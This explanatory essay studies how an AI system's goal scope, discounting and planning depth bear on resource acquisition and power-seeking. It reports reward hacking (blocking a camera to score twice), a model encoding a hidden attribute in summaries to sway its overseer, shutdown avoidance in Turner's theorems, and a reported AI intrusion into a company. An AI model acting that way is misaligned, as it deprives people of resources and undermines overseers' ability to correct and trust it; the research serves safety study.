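People call a goal "narrow" when it concerns only one kind of thing, such as paperclips, and also when it concerns only a small region, such as this desk today. A goal can be narrow in one sense and very wide in the other. "As many paperclips as possible" concerns one kind of object, but at any place and date. "Leave this desk in good order tonight" covers papers, pens, cables and coffee cups, but nothing beyond the desk or after tonight.

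A goal that concerns only one kind of object can still refer to a large part of the world, because objects of one kind can take up any amount of space and material. Knowing that an AI system only cares about paperclips is therefore not enough to show that it is harmless. Someone making that argument would need to show that its goal concerns only a small region.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made paperclips a standard example in discussions of AI risk. The table compares three versions of the paperclip goal with the tidy desk.

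| Goal | What it counts | Where | When | Can a finite achievement satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As many paperclips as possible | Paperclips | Anywhere | Any time | No |
| Exactly one million paperclips | Paperclips | Anywhere | Any time | Yes |
| One million paperclips, with certainty | Paperclips, and the AI's own confidence in the total | Anywhere | Any time | Not if complete certainty is impossible |
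| This desk in good order tonight | Everything on the desk | One desk | One night | Yes |

The wording "exactly one million" still leaves unclear when the paperclips have to exist. If the AI only has to have made a million, it doesn't matter what happens to them later, but if a million have to exist forever, the AI must protect them from rust and from anyone who might take them.

### Why a capped goal may leave a reason to keep checking

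Bostrom argues that even an AI with a limited target might never stop. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of his discussion, gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it still can't completely rule out that it miscounted or that its memory of making them is false, so trying to become more certain that there are ten is always worth more to it than stopping.

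Suppose the AI values a world with exactly a million paperclips at 1 and any other world at 0. It has made what looks like a million, and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it miscounted. Each recount would find and correct nine out of ten remaining errors, so the first raises the chance of success from 0.99 to 0.999 and the second raises it to 0.9999. The tenth adds only nine chances in a trillion, but if recounting is free, the AI still does better by recounting than by stopping.

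Recounting with the same faulty camera might repeat the same error, so the AI would have a reason to build other instruments, and more computers to analyse what they record. Bostrom calls the result "infrastructure profusion", meaning that an AI turns most of the available resources into equipment for pursuing its goal.

The recounts in this example are useful only because the AI can correct the number of paperclips if it finds an error. If it could no longer add or remove paperclips, recounting would not change the number. An AI whose goal includes certainty would still have a reason to recount, because its own confidence is part of that goal.

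The AI doesn't need patience or deep planning to keep recounting. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of a recount that takes one step falls by a tenth but stays positive. An AI that looks one step ahead can see the benefit of one recount, carry it out, and then see the benefit of the next. Building a new factory for measuring instruments would require more foresight.

One reply is that checking always uses time and resources. If each recount uses resources that the AI values at 0.0001 on the same scale, it makes two and stops, because the third would add only 0.00009. People similarly stop counting because they have other things to do. But this works only if the AI cares about the resources it uses. An AI whose only goal is a million paperclips loses nothing by its own standards when it uses up someone else's electricity.

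Another reply is to add a deadline. If the goal is to have exactly a million paperclips at midnight, nothing the AI does at one in the morning can affect whether it succeeded. Asking for the paperclips "as soon as possible" doesn't have the same effect, because an AI that finished quickly could still go on checking and correcting its work. Before midnight, the deadline limits what the AI has time to build but doesn't otherwise restrain it.

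A repeating goal might discourage extreme checking without ending the work. If an AI that must make a million paperclips every year seized a power station to recount this year's paperclips, people might shut it down, and it would then miss its targets in future years. For most such schemes, that risk would probably be greater than the tiny chance of finding another error. But if the goal has no final year, the AI also has a reason to make sure nobody ever shuts it down.

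The designers could also tell the AI to stop once it is 99.9 per cent confident. In the example, it would stop after one recount, but it would still be free to reach 99.9 per cent by any method. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) discusses the economist Herbert Simon's proposal for agents that accept any plan above a certain standard, and warns that such an agent could meet its standard by building a second, powerful agent to pursue the goal.

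These replies show that a designer can remove the reason for endless checking, but capping the number of paperclips may not be enough.

### Deadlines and discounting

A deadline is a fixed date, while discounting depends on how long after the choice an outcome comes. An observer can tell them apart by offering the same choice twice, a week apart.

On 1 June, and again on 8 June, a warehouse robot can have 10 parcels on the shelf that day or 20 parcels five days later. The table shows how much three robots value the 20 later parcels, compared with a value of 10 for the immediate ones. The discount factors are per day.

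| Robot | Offer on 1 June | Offer on 8 June |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9, no deadline | 11.8, waits | 11.8, waits |
| γ = 0.8, no deadline | 6.6, takes 10 | 6.6, takes 10 |
| No discounting, goal ends on 10 June | 20, waits | 0, takes 10 |

The discounting robots make the same choice both times because the delays are the same. The robot with a deadline changes its choice because the first delivery would arrive on 6 June and the second on 13 June.

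The observer should keep the delays the same each time the choice is repeated. If the delivery dates stayed the same instead, a hyperbolic discounter might also change its mind as they came closer, like the man who planned to wait for $1,500 and then took $1,000. The two offers also have to fall on different sides of the deadline. If both deliveries were due before 10 June, the third robot would wait each time and look like a very patient agent with no deadline.

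A robot that expects the company to scrap it on 10 June may behave as if it had a deadline, even if it wants parcels on shelves after that date. The observer can check by arranging for the later parcels to arrive without the robot's help, since a robot that wants them there would still value them.

Some time limits sound like deadlines but move forward each day. "Deal with whatever is due in the next seven days", applied each morning, has no final date. A robot with this goal would make the same choice on 1 June and 8 June. Its choices would match those of a discounter that gives full weight to the next seven days and none to anything later, so this test can't tell the two apart.

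### How a small goal can have a large footprint

Someone who hopes every whale survives but only signs a petition has a wide goal and a tiny footprint. The opposite combination, a narrow goal with a large footprint, matters more for safety. AI agents' intrusion into an outside company may be an example, since METR reported in August 2026 that it seemed aimed mainly at understanding how a test was scored.

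Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a mathematical model to show when an agent would interfere with parts of the world its goal doesn't mention. They divide the universe into regions. At each step, the agent acts in every region, and each region changes according to the action taken there. Some actions need resources, such as energy or technology, and some produce them. The agent can use resources from one region in any other.

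The agent judges a plan by the state of the universe when the plan ends. The total value is

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + U_n(s_n)

where s₁ is the final state of region 1, U₁ is the value the agent gives to that state, and so on for all n regions. The agent is indifferent to a region if it gives every possible state of that region the same value. It then chooses the plan with the highest total.

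Suppose a gardening robot cares only about one garden, and it can pump water from the pond next door without using up anything it needs elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call an opportunity like this a "free lunch" if it requires no resources from outside the region (here, the pond), and a "cheap lunch" if the agent has to lend some.

They first prove that when such an opportunity exists, and any resources it needs are not in use elsewhere, at least one of the agent's best plans takes resources from the region. Other plans that leave the region alone may be equally good. In the example, the robot might drain the pond even if the garden has all the water it needs, because draining the pond doesn't hinder its goal.

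The conclusion is stronger when the resources are useful. If the robot can achieve a garden worth 50 without the pond's water and one worth 80 with it, every best plan takes the water. This remains true if the robot cares slightly about the pond. If it counts the worst possible damage to the pond as a loss of 20, taking the water still leaves it 10 better off, because the garden gains 30. If it counts draining the pond as a loss of 40, it leaves the water where it is.

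Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a "Bit Universe", in which every region is a row of bits. Each bit is 0, 1 or X (used up). Burning a 0 or a 1 gives the agent one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. Changing a 0 to a 1 uses one unit. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

For example, suppose there are two regions of four bits each, all starting at 0, and the agent cares only about the first. If it uses only that region, it can burn two bits and change the other two to 1. If it burns all four bits in the second region, it has enough energy to change all four in the first to 1. The second region ends up as four Xs, although the agent's goal doesn't refer to it.

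Caring about the second region doesn't necessarily protect it. An agent that wants 1s there too will burn or change nearly every 0 it finds. Any people who live there and want some of the bits to stay at 0 lose either way. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that safety requires a goal that reflects what people want for the region, or an agent that doesn't maximise in this way.

Capping the goal can remove the agent's need for the second region's energy. Suppose the agent in the two-region example wants two 1s and gives no extra value to a third or fourth. It can reach its target without touching the second region. It might still burn the bits there if there is no penalty for doing so, but even a very small penalty would stop it. If the agent doubts that its first two changes worked, spare energy becomes valuable again for repairs.

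### The assumptions behind the result

The agent in this model has no time preference, because it values only the final state, however long it takes to reach. It also has unlimited planning depth, because it compares every possible plan. An impatient robot might leave the pond alone if the pump took ten years to build, and a shallow planner might never discover that a pump would help. The result therefore concerns agents that are patient and plan perfectly, even when their goals cover only one garden.

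The model also assumes that acting in one region never takes time away from another. A real robot can't weed while it is pumping out the pond. This assumption matters for the common objection that resources are so plentiful that a powerful AI would have no need to compete with people for them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares attribute this objection to the physicist Frank Tipler.

They reply that an AI might gather resources in space and still take those on Earth. To show that it would leave Earth alone, we would have to show that Earth's resources are not worth the effort of taking. They point out that each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and that the plants and other living matter on it hold about another 100 million joules on average. The reply works if the AI can expand in every direction at once. If its machines are scarce, it should first send them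 wherever they gather the most, which may not be Earth.

Other people might also make taking resources less worthwhile. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that their agent would trade with people as long as it gained more from trade than from force. They argue that this offers little protection against an AI much more powerful than humanity. Their model doesn't establish that an AI would become so powerful, and it can include other agents only if the main agent can predict how they will respond.

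Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that Benson-Tilsen and Soares's result depends on detailed rules about regions and resources, so it offers limited support for claims about a wide range of situations. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say their model can't show when an agent with limited abilities would start to behave this way. The model does show that an agent with a small goal may still have a large footprint.

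### Testing the scope of an AI system's goal

Researchers could measure an AI system's goal scope by changing the number, place and date of an outcome one at a time. They might offer a system the chance to prevent 10 faults or 1,000, then 10 faults in its own project or in another team's, then 10 faults this month or next year. If its effort stops rising beyond a certain number, its goal may have a cap. If its effort depends on the date, they can repeat the offer a week later with the same delays to check whether the system has a fixed deadline. They should describe each outcome fully, because a system might otherwise fail to respond only because it hasn't foreseen the benefit.

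Most existing tests use questions about hypothetical outcomes. *Utility Engineering* varied the number of lives at stake and the country where people lived, then calculated how many lives in one country a model treated as equal to a given number in another. GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. Its stated preferences therefore covered people in many countries, though unequally.

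The researchers fitted these answers with logarithmic curves, on which every doubling of the number adds the same amount of value. Such a curve never levels off, so fitting one can't show whether the model would stop wanting more beyond some number. To test that, they would have to compare how well it fits with how well a curve with an upper limit fits.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they had chosen over others. They asked seven models to choose between outcomes, including saving various numbers of people of different nationalities. The choices were consistent enough that a ranking fitted to some of them correctly predicted 94 per cent of those held out.

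The researchers then gave the models writing and translation tasks, presented as a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top third or the bottom third of that model's ranking. Judges compared the two entries without knowing which outcome each was written for. Excluding ties, they preferred the entry written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

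Simply urging the models to make an effort produced the preferred entry 77 per cent of the time, so they could have done better work. They didn't ignore the sponsor completely, because when the prize would fund something harmful, judges preferred their entry to one written with no sponsor only 40.5 per cent of the time. That may reflect training to avoid helping with harmful projects, and the models may not have believed that any sponsor existed. But the experiment is a good reason not to treat a model's answers about distant people as proof that it has a goal concerning them.

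Tests of whether AI models follow time limits have also used hypothetical choices. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that several of the most capable models almost always followed a stated time limit when choosing between payments, while smaller models often didn't.

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested caps by having models choose, at each of 100 steps, how much to add to a quantity that also rose or fell at random. A model had to keep the quantity close to a target, which sometimes meant adding nothing. The model earned one point for each unit it added, but when the quantity was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of the difference.

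The two models tested, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, mostly succeeded when the task had one quantity. When it had two independent quantities, both models sometimes pushed one far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept increasing the amount it added by 5 units per step, with a few interruptions. By step 99, one quantity was 10,984 above its target of 100. The model added 325 units at that step, for which it gained 325 points but lost more than 100,000.

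The model may have had an unlimited goal, or it may just have been continuing the pattern of its earlier answers, which Pihlakas and Kuriakose list as a possible explanation. Since the model could do the task without seeing its past actions, removing them from the prompt would help show which explanation is right. Pihlakas and Kuriakose ran each test ten times per model and give no overall failure rates, and both models are now old, so we can't use the results to estimate how common the problem is in current systems.

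An agent may also fail to stop because of the software around it. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes how an agent program calls a language model, runs the tools the model selects, gives it the results and repeats until the task is complete or the program reaches a limit on turns, time or spending. Without a working limit, this loop can continue indefinitely. An agent that keeps repeating a finished task may therefore have a limited goal and a faulty program. An agent that stops after 50 turns may have done so only because it reached its turn limit, which researchers can check by raising the limit to 500.

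## What a training set-up fixes and what it leaves open

Anyone who can read an agent's settings can look up its turn limit without running an experiment. Training records may also list the discount factor, episode length, reward window and search budget. These numbers show what the training favoured, but the trained system's own time preference, planning depth and goal scope may not match them.

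### Two readings of the discount factor

Economists usually treat γ as a fact about a person to be discovered, while engineers choose its value. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, traces the economists' view to Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1960 derived exponential discounting from assumptions about people's preferences. He assumed, among other things, that people want a reward sooner rather than later and that only the delays matter to them, not the calendar dates.

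In reinforcement learning, setting γ below 1 also has two practical uses. It keeps total reward finite, since a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10 at γ = 0.9 but is infinite at γ = 1. It also guarantees that the standard calculation settles on an answer, because each round of updates multiplies the largest possible error by γ. Reducing that error to half a per cent of its starting size takes about 50 rounds at γ = 0.9 and more than 500 at γ = 0.99. An engineer short of computing time therefore has a reason to choose 0.9 regardless of how much she values later rewards.

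Rawat's running example is a manager who decides each period whether to keep or replace a bus engine. A good engine earns 1 and has an even chance of wearing out, a worn one earns 0.2, and a replacement costs 0.5. The best policy is to replace every worn engine at γ = 0.9, but never to replace one at γ = 0.5. An economist who saw a manager run worn engines indefinitely might conclude that he was impatient, while an engineer whose program did the same would probably raise γ and train it again.

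### Lowering the factor to learn from little data

A designer may also lower γ because she has too little data. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, showed why this can help. In the method they studied, a program keeps an estimate V(s) of the value of each state s. When it moves from s to s′ and receives a reward r, it adjusts V(s) in proportion to the error

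r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose the designer wants values calculated at γ = 0.99 but trains at γ = 0.9. Multiplying the error by 0.99/0.9, or 1.1, gives

1.1r + 0.99V(s′) − 1.1V(s) = [1.1r + 0.99V(s′) − V(s)] − 0.1V(s)

The part in square brackets is the error for a program that trains at 0.99 with rewards a tenth larger. The last term pulls every estimate towards zero. Training at 0.9 is therefore equivalent to training at 0.99 with slightly larger rewards, slightly smaller adjustments and a penalty on large estimates. With little data, a few lucky rewards can make a state look much better than it is, and the penalty limits this overestimate.

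Amit and colleagues tested the effect of training with a lower discount factor, γ, on 1,000 randomly generated grids of 16 squares. The program estimated the value of moving at random, and they always calculated the correct answer at γ = 0.99. When data were scarce, training with a lower γ made the estimates more accurate. It helped less when the data covered the grid unevenly, and a standard penalty on large parameters worked about as well.

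Lowering γ can still change what a program learns to do. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* describes a fork with a reward of 10 on the left and a reward of 200 on the right, which is worth 200γ⁴ at the start. The right-hand reward is worth 5.1 at γ = 0.4 and 12.5 at γ = 0.5, and it becomes the better choice when γ rises above about 0.47. These are calculated values, but a program that learned them accurately at γ = 0.4 would take the 10, even if its designer strongly preferred the 200 and had lowered γ only to cope with scarce data.

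The same paper reports an experiment in which programs learned to collect 40 rewards scattered over a grid, using ten values of γ from 0.5 to 1. Their score was the total collected, regardless of when. A γ of 1 matches that score exactly, but the programs did best at 0.938 when the rewards were close together and at 0.969 when they were more spread out. An engineer who cared only about the total would therefore have chosen one of those lower values.

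A trained program may not use the discount factor γ at all. If it has learned only to turn left at this fork, it will still turn left when the jackpot rises to 2,000. An impatient agent with γ = 0.4 would value that jackpot at 51 and turn right. Someone relying on the raised-payoff test might therefore mistake a fixed habit for shallow planning.

### Episode length

An episode is one complete run of a training task. Suppose a warehouse robot trains in episodes of one day, and its reward is the number of parcels on shelves at midnight. Nothing that happens the next day can affect that reward.

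The robot might learn the goal of having parcels on shelves at midnight, or of having parcels on shelves at any time. On most days, both goals lead to the same actions and earn the same reward. They differ only when the robot can shelve more parcels tomorrow by shelving fewer today, for example by stopping ten minutes early to charge its battery. If such opportunities are common in training, the reward will favour a robot that ignores them. If they never arise, we can't tell from the episode length which goal the robot learned.

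The length of training examples can also affect how long an agent keeps working. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared agents trained on recorded runs of different lengths. On one simple task, the agent trained on runs up to twice as long succeeded in three of eight attempts instead of five, and took 23 rounds per attempt instead of 13. On another, it often produced a working program, noticed a small formatting fault and then broke the program while trying to fix it. Changing the length of the examples was enough to produce this behaviour, which looks like the pursuit of a goal that nothing can satisfy.

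### The reward window

The reward window is the stretch of future reward that a training method credits to an action. A long window doesn't guarantee that an agent learns which early actions mattered. *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization* (Yang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) points out that methods such as GRPO, which train language-model agents on final outcomes, give every decision in a run the same credit. If an agent succeeds after 50 actions, the useless ones get as much credit as the decisive one. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of such agents, a single final reward becomes a sparser and noisier guide to each step as runs get longer.

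A short window doesn't prevent an agent from learning actions whose benefits come much later. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) used a one-step window to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. Some hacks take several steps, and a person checking each step may not notice anything wrong. Ordinary training can teach an agent these hacks because it credits the early steps with the reward that comes at the end.

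MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It credits each action only with

r = r_I + r_A

where r_I is the reward the task gives immediately and r_A is an overseer's judgement of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this judgement without waiting to see what happens. The site manager has a similar arrangement, because her firm pays her every month for work that it expects to lead to a finished hospital.

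### The camera experiment

In one experiment, an agent on a small grid had to push a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box entering the hole. The agent earned 1 for each box and lost 0.01 per step, so it could earn more by blocking the camera and then pushing in two boxes. For MONA, Farquhar and colleagues based the overseer's approval on how valuable each position would be to an agent that behaved as intended.

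*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final results from data that Farquhar and colleagues released. Heath also tried replacing the exact approval with approval from two simple programs trained to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to the hack. The table includes that version's best run.

| Training method | Blocked the camera to score twice | Did the task as intended |
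|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

When the overseer's approval was exact, the agent learned to work towards the hole, even though the method never credited its early moves with the reward for reaching it. The foresight came from the overseer, so an agent that had learned only what the overseer approved of would keep making the approved moves even if they stopped leading to the hole.

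This experiment uses a one-step window, which has the same effect on training as setting γ to 0. The code sets γ to 1, so someone who read only that number would wrongly expect a perfectly patient agent.

The result for learned approval is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that rarely does the task may not be competent enough to cheat. Heath trained these agents for about 3,000 steps at most, compared with roughly a million in the original experiment, and ran most versions only once. Longer training might improve their performance or bring the cheating back.

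### What MONA costs

An agent trained with MONA misses good strategies that the overseer can't recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it could have discovered "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players until the game was over. MONA also can't prevent a hack that takes only one step. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for current systems, which they think don't need its protection.

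Lengthening the window recovers some performance but weakens the protection. In the camera experiment, agents needed a longer window to do the task well when the overseer's judgements were noisy, but agents with longer windows were also more likely to block the camera.

When the window spans several steps, rewards outside it can also influence an action indirectly. If the window covers the current step and the next one, the reward at step three isn't credited to the action at step one. But it affects what the agent learns to do at step two, which changes the reward at step two, and the first action does get credit for that. Farquhar and colleagues expect this indirect influence to be milder than that of ordinary training, though hard to predict.

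Someone inspecting a training set-up also needs to know how the overseer reached its judgements. In another experiment, a language model had to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the summary. The researchers had set up the task so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. When they based the overseer's approval on decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from the summaries, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries. The window was still one step long, but the later decision affected the reward for that step.

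### Search budget

A search budget limits how many steps or positions a program can examine before it acts. It is the setting closest to planning depth, but programs with the same budget can search to different depths. Rawat describes Claude Shannon's 1950 proposals for a chess program that could either search every line to a fixed depth or follow only the promising ones. With about 30 legal moves in each position, searching every line to four plies produces about 810,000 final positions. A program that followed only promising moves could look much further ahead with the same budget.

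A program can also choose well without searching. In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel wrote a checkers program that learned to score positions. After studying about 174,000 expert moves from books, it ranked the book's move first or second 64 per cent of the time. It could do this without looking ahead because its scores reflected some of the experts' foresight.

Chen and colleagues' four-in-a-row results suggest that a program can have a large search budget without using what it finds. Developers can also change the budget after training, so the training record may not show how far the system searches once deployed.

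### Whether goals grow beyond their training

The researcher Richard Ngo expects training tasks to be smaller and shorter than many of the jobs people will want AI to do. Training therefore won't directly select for goals that cover the whole world or the distant future, but he argues that an AI may develop them anyway. An agent forms its goals from learned concepts, which it can apply in new settings. If developers always reward an agent for gathering resources in a small simulated world, it may learn to want as many resources as possible anywhere.

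Ngo's main example is people who spend their lives trying to change the whole world or influence future centuries, though evolution never strongly favoured caring about either. He also expects developers to encourage wider goals, because an AI that runs a company would have to weigh consequences years away.

Katja Grace thinks it is unclear whether short-term training would produce long-term goals. Human goals can grow well beyond the conditions that shaped them, but this doesn't show how often the same would happen in AI. Evolution is also an imperfect comparison for training in short episodes, because natural selection has no fixed point after which consequences stop counting. For example, a trait that helps someone's grandchildren can spread.

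Ngo takes seriously the possibility that very capable AIs will be less focused on large-scale goals than people are. He points out that humans came to dominate the world through many people making small improvements to their own position, without anyone planning over centuries.

An AI might also acquire a wide goal before reinforcement learning begins. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Anders notes that the text used to train language models often refers to an AI by a single model name. A model might therefore start by pursuing reward for every copy of itself, not just for the current episode. That goal could survive if later training does little or nothing to counter it. The warehouse robot's wider goal could survive in the same way if training never made the robot choose between today's parcels and tomorrow's.

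*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) tested whether a small language model trained on four-step workflows could complete longer ones. The model completed all 20 four-step test tasks, but only five of 20 with eight steps and none of 20 with sixteen. The same kind of model trained on sixteen-step examples completed 17 of 20 sixteen-step tasks, so this kind of model could learn the longer tasks.

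*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent trained to reach nearby goals will also get better at reaching distant ones. The main condition is that the agent does about as well when given only the final goal as when given a series of points along the way.

Neither result shows what a trained system's goal is. The model that failed every sixteen-step task might have had a goal that covered only four steps, or it might have had the final result as its goal and been unable to reach it.

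## When an agent has reason to seek power

Suppose an AI system's goal is to grow flowers. It can plant now with the land and tools it has, or first spend time acquiring more land, money and machines. These resources give it power, meaning the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Whether the system has a reason to gain power first depends on its goal scope, its time preference and how well it plans.

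### A simple condition

The condition below is an illustration, not an established result. Count what the system would achieve by planting now as 1. If it seeks power first, it has a probability p of success, and after a delay T it achieves M times as much. It achieves nothing while it waits, and nothing at all if it fails. Gaining power first is then worthwhile if

p × M × D(T) > 1

where D is the system's discount function.

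Goal scope limits M. If the goal is to grow as many flowers as possible, anywhere, then a thousand times as much land could make M about 1,000. If the goal is to have one garden in full flower, and 90 per cent of it is already in flower, M can't exceed 1/0.9, or about 1.11. If the goal ends before the power arrives, M is zero. M also depends on how much the system values each extra flower. If value grows with the square root of the number of flowers, 100 times as many flowers makes M only 10.

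Time preference sets D(T). Planning ability affects p, because a better planner makes fewer mistakes. A ten-step route works 48 per cent of the time if each step has a 93 per cent chance of success, and 90 per cent of the time if each step has a 99 per cent chance. A shallow planner may also never find the route, in which case it doesn't seek power however large M is.

The table shows how large M has to be when p is 0.5. The last row uses the average discount rate that Kirby and colleagues found among people who did not use drugs.

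| Time preference | Five-week route | Five-year route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5% a year | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 50% a year | 2.1 | 15.2 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.013 per day | 2.9 | 49 |

Impatience deters an agent from slow routes to power but hardly at all from fast ones. A system that discounts at 50 per cent a year needs a fifteenfold gain to justify five years of preparation, but only slightly more than a twofold gain to justify five weeks. Software can sometimes gain control of other computers in much less than five weeks. The intrusion that METR examined in 2026, for example, need not have involved any concern for the distant future.

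When an agent's goal is nearly satisfied, seeking power can gain it little, however quickly it succeeds. If M is capped at 1.11 and the chance of success, p, is 0.5, the attempt is worth at most 0.56 even if it takes no time. It would be worthwhile only if p were above 90 per cent.

A hyperbolic discounter may intend to seek power and never begin. Suppose M is 20 and k is 0.013. Starting the five-year route today isn't worthwhile, because that requires an M of 49. Starting it in a year looks worthwhile, because viewed from today that requires an M of only about 10. But once the year has passed, starting requires an M of 49 again. The system would start only if it could commit itself, for example by setting up another program to begin automatically.

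### When failure costs little

The condition assumes that a failed attempt leaves the system with nothing. If it could instead go back to planting with its original tools, the condition would be

D(T) × (p × M + 1 − p) > 1

At 50 per cent a year, the five-week route then needs an M of only 1.08. Even the garden that is 90 per cent in flower allows a higher M than that. A satisfiable goal limits the gain from seeking power, but a small gain is reason enough when the system has little to lose by trying.

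This gives the people in charge some influence over the result. If they are likely to notice a failed attempt and shut the system down, the original condition is more accurate. If they wouldn't notice, or would let it continue, a limited goal offers much less protection.

The agent must also be able to gain more resources. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, success is certain and the agent loses nothing by waiting, so any M above 1 gives it a reason to take resources. Most real attempts to gain resources are riskier and slower.

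### Results that hold for impatient agents

The condition needs a value for M, which depends on the goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, examines what agents would do across many possible goals.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" represents the world as a finite set of states, such as rooms a robot can occupy. The agent receives a reward for each state it visits and always follows the best possible policy, so its planning depth is unlimited. To find out what is best for "most" goals, the paper swaps a set of rewards among the states in every possible way and counts how many of the resulting goals each action is best for.

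They measure the power of a state s by how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions R:

POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the total discounted reward that the best policy earns starting from s. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step. If every state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, an agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2. An agent that can stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such rewards. Neither figure depends on γ.

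Some of Turner and colleagues' results hold at every discount factor (γ) from 0 to 1. For most reward functions, a state with more options has at least as much power as a state with fewer, and an action that keeps more options open is at least as likely to be best. Turner and colleagues suggest, for instance, that a robot will tend not to break a vase straight away, because it can't undo the damage later. At γ = 0, the agent considers only the next state, so an action that keeps more options open may be only as likely to be best as one that keeps fewer.

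However, these results use a strict definition of "more options". The larger set of options has to contain a copy of the smaller one, including how long each option takes to reach. A corridor with three rooms offers more than a corridor with two if the distances match, but not necessarily if the three rooms are farther away. Turner and colleagues describe the symmetries their results require as "hard-to-satisfy".

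### Results that need patience

The finding most relevant to AI risk is that agents tend to avoid being shut down, but Turner and colleagues prove it only for γ = 1. Such an agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so temporary rewards don't affect its choices. Shutting down would leave it in one state for ever, while staying on usually lets it choose among many long-run outcomes, one of which is likely to be better. In the video game Pac-Man, an agent with a ghost on its left would do better to avoid it under most reward functions, including many unrelated to the game's score.

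A small example shows why patience matters here. A robot can shut down now, or spend one extra step in a corridor and then stay in room A or room B. Shutdown, room A and room B give rewards of 1, 2 and 3 per step, in any of six possible orders, and the corridor gives no reward. At γ = 1, the robot shuts down only if shutdown gives 3, so it chooses a room in four of the six orders. At γ = 0.5, the extra step halves the value of the rooms. A room that gives 3 is then worth less than a shutdown that gives 2, so the robot shuts down in four of the six.

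In Turner and colleagues' counts, the corridor's reward also varies, so the agent sometimes receives reward during the walk. The example resembles that of the flower-growing system, which achieves nothing while acquiring land.

They also show that if one action gains more power than another at γ = 1, it still does when γ is close enough to 1. But they leave open whether that action is also the best choice for most reward functions at those values of γ. They conjecture that optimal agents with γ near 1 would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

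Even for patient agents, the most powerful position isn't always the best one to aim for. In one example, one action leads towards three final states and another leads towards only two of them. The first action gives the agent more power (3/4 against 2/3), but the second is the better choice two-thirds of the time. The agent knows its own goal, and the state it wants most is usually one of the two that the second action leads towards, so gaining the extra option would be a detour.

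An agent may also be unable to use the power that a position offers. Turner and colleagues describe a choice between two positions. From the left one, the agent can easily reach two final states. From the right one, it can reach three, but two of them each require one specific action out of an astronomically large number. A perfect planner has more power on the right, but an agent that learns by trial and error can do more on the left, because on the right it will almost certainly find only one of the three final states.

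A common objection is that trained AI systems aren't optimal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) reply by studying other ways of making decisions, from random choice to choices based on learning. They find that many are "retargetable", meaning that changing the goal can redirect what the agent does, and argue that this can produce the same tendency to seek power. Their reply relaxes the assumption of perfect planning, but it doesn't establish how impatient a particular system is or how much it has to gain.

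### When options can't be ranked by power

Tarsney uses decision trees in which the agent's goal assigns a value to each final outcome, with no discount for delay. "Flowers now" and "flowers in five years" could count as different outcomes, but there is no particular reason to expect a randomly chosen goal to favour the earlier one. His agents also evaluate the whole tree, so there is no limit on how far ahead they plan.

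He defines an agent's power by the chances it can give to different outcomes. If one option lets an agent do everything a second option would and more, an agent with a random goal is more likely to choose the first. If the first option extends the range of chances the agent can give in every direction, almost any agent will choose it, and will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to get it.

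Many goals give an agent a reason to survive. If it survives, it can usually do nothing, which leads to roughly what would have happened without it, but it also has other choices. Many goals give an agent a reason to get free information too, because it can always ignore what it learns and act as it would have done before.

Most real choices involve tradeoffs, and Tarsney shows that in these cases we often can't say which option gives an agent more power without knowing something about its goal. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25 per cent, with the remaining 75 per cent split equally among the other nine.

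| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are good | **100% chance of a good outcome** | 92% |
| Hard to please: one outcome is good | 11% | **25% chance of a good outcome** |

The easy-to-please agent wants protection against its one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent wants help reaching its one good outcome. No measure of power that ignores their goals can predict both agents' choices.

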